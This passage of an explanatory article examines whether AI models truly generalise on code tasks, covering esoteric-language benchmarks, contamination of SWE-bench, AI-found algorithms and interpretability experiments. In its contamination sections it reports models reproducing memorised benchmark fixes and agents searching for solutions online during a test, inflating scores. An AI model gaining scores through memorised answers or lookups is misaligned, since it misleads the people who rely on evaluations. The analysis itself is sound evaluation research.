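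Nothing in the prompt suggested this strategy. To find out how much it mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly, without generators. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Some of the drop may come from poorer testing, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the command line, which the agents had also used to test their programs. The agents did almost as well with generators in other languages as with Python ones. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

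Even the reduced scores are far higher than those in EsoLang-Bench, where GPT-5.4 never solved more than five Brainfuck problems. Only 20 of the problems are Easy, so at least nine of the 29 solved must be from the higher tiers, where no model had solved any before.

### Generalisation, or a way back to Python?

Metaprogramming can be seen as a way of avoiding the unfamiliar language. The agent plans in Python and needs to get only a few short pieces of Brainfuck right, each of which it can test. Generating Brainfuck from another language isn't a new idea either, so the strategy may have been in the training data. On this view, the experiment is further evidence for the small-shift reading, since the agents succeeded by turning the problem into a familiar one.

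Human programmers also use programs to generate code, though. Hardly anyone writes machine code by hand, and a person who built a compiler for an unfamiliar processor would get credit for understanding the processor. A program that generates Brainfuck only works if its author knows what each Brainfuck command does and how to combine the commands to do arithmetic. Turning a new problem into a familiar one is a large part of what people mean by generalising, and it takes more than access to tools. GPT-5.4 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 had the same tools and solved hardly any Brainfuck problems.

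Not knowing the strategy doesn't explain the weaker agents' poor results. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them a written description of it, and separately added a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
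| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6. It could use the tools but not build them, while Haiku 4.5 could do neither.

Scores with tools are weak evidence of whether models can work out what code does, in either direction, because an agent that can run a program doesn't need to predict its output. The 29 problems that GPT-5.4 solved by writing Brainfuck directly are more informative, because it had to keep track of cells and loops itself, without Python. That result counts against the idea that models are helpless outside familiar languages, but it is well short of the 80 out of 80 that the same model solved in Python. Because these languages are so awkward to use, nobody can say how much of the difference is due to unfamiliarity.

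Scores on ordinary software tasks would not have predicted these results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real projects, the six agents are within 7 points of each other, and Kimi K2.5 (76.8%) is barely behind GPT-5.4 (78.2%). Averaged over the four esoteric languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 11% and GPT-5.4 scored 99.7%. GPT-5.4's score leaves almost no room to measure improvement in newer models on these problems when they have tools, but there is still plenty of room when they have to write the Brainfuck code themselves.

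## Do problems newer than the training data and new algorithms show generalisation?

Nobody outside the developers knows how much Brainfuck or Cangjie code is in a model's training data. Problems written after the training data end give a firmer guarantee of unfamiliarity, because the model can't have memorised their answers. It also can't have memorised an algorithm that nobody had found. In 2026, AI systems produced several such algorithms, including one that overturned a standard assumption of computer science.

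### Testing before and after the cutoff

Jain and colleagues recorded the release date of each contest problem in LiveCodeBench, so that a drop in a model's score on problems released after its knowledge cutoff would suggest it had memorised answers to earlier ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several later benchmarks that do the same for bug fixing.

A new problem can still be of a familiar kind. For instance, the housing problem that `maximizeTheProfit` solves is a textbook exercise with a story added. The exercise is to choose non-overlapping intervals with the highest total value, and a model that knows the textbook method can solve a newer version with a different story. So when a model scores equally well on problems from before and after its training cutoff, as the reasoning models did on Yang and colleagues' LeetCode problems, memorised answers probably don't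 explain the score, but the small-shift reading still might.

The newer problems may also be easier or harder than the older ones. Comparing models with different training cutoffs on the same problems is one way to check. If each model's score drops on problems published after its own cutoff, memorisation is the likely cause, but if all the scores drop at the same date, the problems probably became harder.

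Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *DSEffi-Bench* from 1,000 questions about slow data-analysis code, posted on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow between 2021 and 2025, and tested 16 models on the resulting programming tasks. They set aside the latest 304 tasks for a separate experiment, which allows a rough comparison by date. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of the latest tasks and, judging by its overall score, about 68% of the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved 63.5% of the latest tasks, but only about 60% of the earlier ones. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and they point in opposite directions, so there is no sign of a general drop on newer tasks. The test is weak, though, because some of the latest 304 posts may predate the models' training cutoffs. Gong and colleagues also warn that AI may have helped to write some of the recent answers, so even a post newer than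 a model's training data may contain the sort of code that models write.

*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) shows how a comparison by date can mislead. The researchers had models repair bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on bugs that developers had fixed after the models' release than on the whole set from the past year. But experts rejected every repair from one of the two agent set-ups, although all had passed the tests. With the other set-up, scores on the newer bugs remained higher, possibly because few of those bugs were of medium or high difficulty.

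### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

The clearest evidence of contamination concerns SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug-fixing problems that Meta used to test its execution traces. The problems and their human-written fixes come from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI, which had published the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

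OpenAI's staff became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems they considered almost impossible. For one of them, a fix to the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Each of the three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the problems, though OpenAI doesn't say how many. Given only the identifier of one Django problem, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from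 outside the benchmark, so general knowledge of popular projects' code may not fully explain these results.

Many of the problems were also unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 that OpenAI's o3 had often failed, and found that 82 of them (59.4%) were extremely difficult or impossible to pass because of faults in the tests or the description. One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. If no model could pass those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score on all 500 problems would be 83.6%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September. It failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, assuming that Vals AI used the original tests. The engineers may have judged some problems too harshly, and a model can sometimes guess a missing name from the surrounding code. But a model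 could also pass these problems by reproducing fixes it had memorised.

### Scores on fresh repairs

The SWE-rebench benchmark regularly collects new problems from GitHub to avoid testing models on old fixes. According to AI-Radar, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 problems from January 2026. It had scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. With only 48 problems, chance could move the score by about 14 points in either direction, about half the 29-point gap.

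We can't attribute the whole gap to memorisation, however. The open-weight model GLM-5 scored 42.1% in the January round, and AI Productivity reports that it scored 62.8% in a later one. Both rounds used fresh problems, so a difference in memorisation is unlikely to explain the increase of about 21 points. The later problems may have been easier, or the organisers may have changed how they ran the models. Since two fresh rounds can differ this much, we can't work out how many points memorisation was worth by comparing one fresh round with SWE-bench Verified.

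OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public problems, as a replacement. When it tested models for contamination, it found fewer and milder signs on this set, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Within eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken too, for example because their tests rejected correct solutions or accepted incomplete ones, and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired set of 642 problems, on which 23 engineers spent 404 hours.

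Using problems newer than the training data also doesn't prevent a model from looking up solutions while it works. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave its agents internet access, and two of them searched a site that hosts GitHub files in 4 of 210 attempts, though all four attempts failed. The researchers also found little overlap between the agents' code and the original human-written changes, which is evidence against word-for-word recall, but the agents could still have remembered the idea behind a change.

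### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that no human had found. It solves 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d),

and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Here, setting a and c to true and b to false works, whatever d is. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰.

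Methods faster than trying every choice have existed for decades, but their worst-case running time still grew like 2^(cn) for some constant c. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that no algorithm can do better, although c may be small. Researchers used the hypothesis to show that many other problems must also be hard.

The new algorithms refute it. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

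2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The O allows for a constant multiplier, which the table leaves out. The exponent is n times a fraction that shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows, so no fixed c can describe it. The table uses logarithms to base 2.

| Number of variables, n | log log n | √(log n) | Fraction of n in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
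| 2²⁵⁶ | 8 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 10 | 32 | 0.31 |

The discovery is a theoretical result, with no practical use as software. A formula would need 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits, for the exponent to halve. The actual algorithm needs an even larger formula. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that it tries every choice unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the 3-SAT programs that people already use.

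### What the humans did, and how they checked the result

Anthropic states on the page for *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input" (about as much text as a hundred novels). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The company describes the text as primarily AI-generated and says that humans understand some parts of it. OpenAI's algorithm also came from one of its models. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls this and other new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still need to turn into understanding.

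Both companies had the result checked with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before by fixed rules. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so someone also has to read that statement. Szeider read the one for OpenAI's proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, working separately, wrote simpler proofs within days.

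### Existence and reliability

These results rule out pure recall. The model can't have copied the algorithm from its training data, because nobody had written it. The training data must also have contained many papers that assumed the hypothesis, so a model that only followed familiar text would have concluded that no such algorithm existed. Older models made a similar mistake when they gave binary search's usual output for a mutant of binary search.

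It is less clear how far the algorithm is from what the model had read. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, some on 3-SAT and others on octonions, a number system with eight dimensions. Two companies' models also reached the result at about the same time, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in the literature. The algorithm may therefore be another new combination of known parts, like the random list programs. But experts had missed this combination for 27 years, which makes it hard to call the shift from the training data small.

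A single discovery shows that a system can succeed at least once, but not how often it does. Earlier in October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. One contains a method, checked in Lean, for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700.

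With that many problems, even a very unreliable system will have something to show. If it solves each of N problems with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.1% and N = 3,720, this comes to 98%. Lean makes such a search practical because it can identify the correct proofs among thousands of failures. But someone who asks a model what a program returns gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right without running the program.

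Experts had failed to solve these open problems, so a success rate below 10% on them doesn't mean that the system is unreliable on ordinary ones. Neither the successes nor the failures show how often a publicly available model would correctly predict the output of an arbitrary unfamiliar program. The models behind the 3-SAT results were internal, and the task was different. A model doesn't have to trace a particular run without error to invent an algorithm and prove that it works. In this case, no such run is possible, because the new part of OpenAI's algorithm only takes effect on formulas too large for any computer.

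## What evidence would decide between the readings?

No finite set of tests can prove that a model predicts the output of every program. A model that gets a million programs right may fail on the next one, and a stored table of a million answers would pass the same test. So a result can help decide between the readings only if it is likely on one and unlikely on another. Near-perfect scores on short Python programs do not meet that condition.

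### Knowing the training data

The small-shift reading is about how far the test programs are from the training data, so nobody can test it properly without knowing what the training data contain. Yang and colleagues could only say they expected the common list functions to be in-distribution and the random programs to be out-of-distribution.

The developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data, but even published data are hard to search. *Olmo 3* (2025) says the developers removed test items from one of the later stages of training, using a program that looks for short runs of text shared with a test. Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for the reinforcement learning stage. The developers have since fixed this. Matching runs of text also misses paraphrases, as *Shortcuts or Memorisation* (2026) acknowledges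 of its own search. That study tested Olmo 3 but searched the training data of its predecessor, Olmo 2.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead, which is more thorough but takes so much computation that they could cover only 1% of the data from the main training stage. They found nothing resembling the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, so they could run a controlled experiment. They trained three models on ordinary data, with and without reworded versions of half the MuSR problems. When these were included, each problem had four reworded versions in every 10,000 training examples. The reworded problems raised scores on the other half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points. Someone who saw only the final scores might have concluded that the models had become better at reasoning in general.

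The same experiment would work for output prediction. Researchers could add a known set of practice programs to an open model's training, then test the model on programs that differ from those by known amounts. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) have published suitable material in *CodeAlchemy*, including data made from execution traces of more than 1.3 million files in 14 languages. Models also have plenty of room to improve on their test of execution prediction, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 5.6% of the answers exactly right.

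A more radical solution is to create all the training data. Jin and Rinard did this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), using Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. They sampled 500,000 programs of 6 to 10 instructions, with only five operations: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example showed five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. A model with 350 million parameters, trained only on these examples, wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

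The training text never showed the grid partway through a run. To test whether the model tracked these intermediate states anyway, Jin and Rinard used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). As the model wrote a program, one probe recovered the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle blocked its way, with an average accuracy of about 79%.

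But the model might have stored only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have computed where they led. To test this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on the same activations after reassigning the instructions' meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have been as accurate as the original ones. Their accuracy fell to 67%, so the model seems to have represented the robot's actual state. A more powerful probe gave weaker evidence, because its accuracy fell only from 82% to 76%.

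This model learned something about intermediate states even though its training text never contained them, which counts against the strictest version of the trained-task reading. But these Karel programs had no loops or conditionals, and the model's task was to write programs, not to predict their outputs.

### Teaching a model something new

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied how far a newly learned skill extends. They used Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model whose training data are secret, so they looked for a task it couldn't do at all. They chose Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a text language for its solutions. A program in this language can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on it, or add a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes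 that contain a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding it for the share of test cases its program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of its attempts succeeded. Then its score rose suddenly, and it went on to solve all 100 test puzzles from the same family.

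In another experiment, the model was trained to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The training set had 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container. The table shows how many new problems the model solved afterwards.

| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same complications, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same complications, easy level | 50–75% |
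| Same complications, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same complications, hard level | under 10% |
| Two complications at once | 60–70% |
| Special motion, such as a path that repeats exactly | close to 0% |

The model could combine complications that it had practised separately, unlike the letter-shifting models that Zhao and colleagues trained, but the skill needed for special kinds of motion did not transfer. Similarity also mattered in Manufactoria, where practice on other pattern puzzles helped the model learn the pattern family, but practice on equally difficult number puzzles did not.

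These results fit the small-shift reading fairly well, but the levels from basic to hard differ in more than their distance from the training problems. The harder levels, for instance, have smaller containers, which cause more collisions. The fall from 70–85% to under 10% could therefore come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

Results from one model may not hold for another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

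They also compared the Qwen model's methods before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that didn't appear in any of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. This could mean that training taught it new methods, but 16 answers is a small sample. A method that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in any of them. The 128 failed attempts at each Manufactoria puzzle are much better evidence that the model learned something new.

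### Clues when the training data are secret

Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading models, so they look for indirect signs of familiarity. In *Learned or Memorized*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) assume that a model's performance drops abruptly after a slight change to an item it has memorised, but gradually if it has learned something more general. They reworded prompts or renamed variables at five increasing levels of change, and defined sensitivity as the largest drop in performance from one level to the next. They tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks.

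The model StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, far higher than its sensitivity on other benchmarks or other models' sensitivity on APPS. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so the method seems to have detected something real. But the data also included another collection, CodeContests, for which the researchers report no such peak.

Djiré and colleagues warn that high sensitivity to small changes in an item can also come from a gap in a model's knowledge. Low sensitivity isn't conclusive either, because a model may tolerate such changes if it has seen very many copies of the item. In output prediction, pattern matching can also still work after renaming.

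A model's written reasoning sometimes shows what it saw in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an example from the foundation's earlier puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The prompt gave the grids as numbers, without naming the test or explaining which colour each number stood for. Yet Gemini 3's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers.

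This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had learned from material about the puzzles, though not that it had seen the private ones used for scoring. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the training data will include some that closely resemble each private puzzle. The foundation believes that something like this less direct route was taken, whether or not anyone intended it, and recommends that private test sets differ in kind from anything public.

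Random programs carry the same risk. Yang and colleagues' paper describes their list-processing language, so a developer could write a similar grammar, sample millions of programs and run them to get the answers. A new program from that grammar would still be unique, but no longer unfamiliar in any useful sense. A private test therefore needs an unpublished grammar as well as unpublished programs.

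### Separating distance from difficulty

A test with known training data and private programs can still mislead if the unfamiliar programs are also harder than the familiar ones, as they were in the bouncing-ball experiment and in Brainfuck. The two sets need to match in the size of their numbers, the depth of their nesting and the number of steps they take to run.

Only steps that affect the answer should count. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic programs with critical paths, in which only some instructions determine the result. Yang and colleagues' random programs can also contain steps that don't affect the result, such as the changes to `a2` in the earlier example.

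Tests should also move away from familiar programs in several steps, because a single comparison can't show where a model begins to fail. When researchers vary several conditions, they should test every combination. In PLSemanticsBench, the random programs differed from the human-written ones in several ways, so the cause of Gemini 2.5 Pro's larger drop on them is unclear.

Prompts and reasoning settings must stay the same, given how much the prompt affected GPT-5.2's scores. There must also be a fixed rule for handling unfinished answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three versions of Olmo 3 on addition problems. For the main accuracy comparison, it excluded the problems each version failed to finish. This left 383 problems for one version and 291 for another, so the versions weren't compared on quite the same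 problems.

Finally, the margin of error has to allow for errors that cluster by program, as GPT-5.2's did on CRUXEval. If a test uses m inputs per program, and answers about the same program have a correlation of ρ, then N answers are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 50 programs with ten inputs each and a correlation of 0.5. The 500 answers are then worth only 500/5.5, or 91. For a difference between two conditions with scores around 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 points either way. With 500 programs and one input each, it would be 5.

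### A test with eight conditions

A test that meets these requirements could combine two sets of rules, two lengths of run and two kinds of program, for eight conditions in all. Here is a program that would suit it:

```python
def f(items):
    x = 5
    for n in items:
        if x > n:
            x = x - n
        else:
            x = x + n
    return x
```

Under the changed rules, which are stated clearly in the prompt, `+` subtracts and `-` adds. The two symbols are also swapped in the program, so its correct values stay the same. The table shows `x` after each item of `[3, 8, 4, 9]`.

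| Item | Correct value, under either set of rules | Value if a model ignores the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | −4 |
| 9 | 15 | −13 |

An answer of −13 would show that the model had gone back to the usual meanings, while 14 would look more like a slip.

Short runs could use lists of 10 items and long runs lists of 100. If the items are random numbers from 1 to 9, `x` stays between 1 and 18, so the numbers don't grow as the run gets longer. Each branch depends on the previous result, so this program, unlike the NAND program, has no obvious formula for skipping ahead.

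The third condition is whether a program combines operations in common or rare ways. Suppose a search of an open training set shows that operation B often uses the result of A, and D often uses the result of C, but B rarely uses the result of C and D rarely uses the result of A. Half the test programs would use the common pairs and half the rare ones. Each operation would appear equally often in both halves, so only the rare combinations would be unfamiliar.

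These eight conditions can't show whether a skill came from direct practice. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of an open model, one with output-prediction problems and one with the same amount of other reasoning practice. Both copies would take the test and give the value of `x` halfway through each run.

| Comparison | General-procedure reading | Small-shift reading | Trained-task reading |
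|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common combinations, short runs | Same score | Lower score on rare ones | Same score, if the practice was varied |
| Long and short runs | Gradual fall, the same for rare and common combinations | Steeper fall for rare combinations | Sharp fall beyond the lengths practised |
| Changed and usual rules | Small drop, with scattered errors | Large drop, with many answers that fit the usual rules | Large drop, with many answers that fit the usual rules |
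| Copies with and without output-prediction practice | Any gain extends to halfway values | Gain mainly on programs like those practised | Large gain on outputs, little on halfway values |

If the general-procedure reading is right, accuracy should also fall with length at a roughly predictable rate. A model that gets 98% of the short runs right should get about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of runs ten times as long right, if its errors are independent. It could do better by catching its own mistakes.

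If scores dropped clearly on rare combinations in short runs under the usual rules, that would count heavily against the general-procedure reading. A drop only under the changed rules would limit that reading to ordinary Python rather than refute it. Equal scores on rare and common combinations in both short and long runs would count against the small-shift reading, as long as the scores were low enough for a difference to show. The trained-task reading would be hard to defend if the copy without output-prediction practice scored as well as the copy with it.

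Someone who favours the small-shift reading could still reply that even the rare combinations were close to the training data. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree on how to measure distance before anyone saw the scores.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers could try to change a value inside a model during a run, rather than infer its method from its answers. In the example above, `x` is 10 after the second item. Suppose they could change the model's internal record of this value to 11 without changing anything else. If the model was executing the program, it should then answer 16, because 11 − 4 = 7 and 7 + 9 = 16. There would be no reason to expect 16 from a model that had got its answer in some other way.

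Dalton tried this with addition, where the intermediate value is the carry from one column to the next. Probes could read the carry from Olmo 3's activations, but changing it was much harder. One method learns which part of the activations to swap between two problems. Tested on 64 pairs of problems, it produced the predicted answer for 1.6% of them in an early version of the model and 12.5% in the final one. A cruder method, which replaced all the activations at certain points, never worked.

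The model may still use carries despite these failures. It may spread the information over many places, or store it in a form that these methods can't isolate. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence about whether a model executes anything. A successful probe is also limited evidence, because the information can be present without the model using it.

Even an intervention that changes the answer can be misleading. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes an attempt to change the intermediate value in a calculation that adds 100 to a number and then doubles it. The researchers inserted activations from one that adds 10 instead. The model's answer mostly shifted towards the other calculation's final result, perhaps because the inserted activations already contained it.

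Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied this kind of intervention to output prediction. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions. In one version the name or comment matched the code, and in the other two a small change made them conflict. The conflicts lowered the accuracy of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by an average of 40 points. That figure probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers kept only examples that misled at least one of the models.

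They then copied activations between matching and conflicting versions to see which ones changed the model's preferred answer. The most influential activations were at the changed word in early layers, at a few other words in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. This shows where a misleading word affects the answer, but not how the model works out the answer without one.

Reasoning models are easier to test this way, because they write down many of their intermediate values. Dalton had each version of Olmo 3 answer problems using reasoning written by the others. All three versions were more accurate with the final version's reasoning, so the written reasoning does affect the answer. For the program above, a researcher could change "10" to "11" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. An answer of 16 would show that the model was calculating from the written value.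 An answer of 15 would be ambiguous, since the model might not have used the written value or might have corrected it.

Repeating this with rare combinations and changed rules would show whether the model relies on the same steps when a program is unfamiliar. That would help separate the general-procedure reading from the small-shift reading. It wouldn't test the trained-task reading, because a model could calculate from its written values in the same way whether it learned to do so by practising output prediction or maths. Settling that question would require comparing models with different training.
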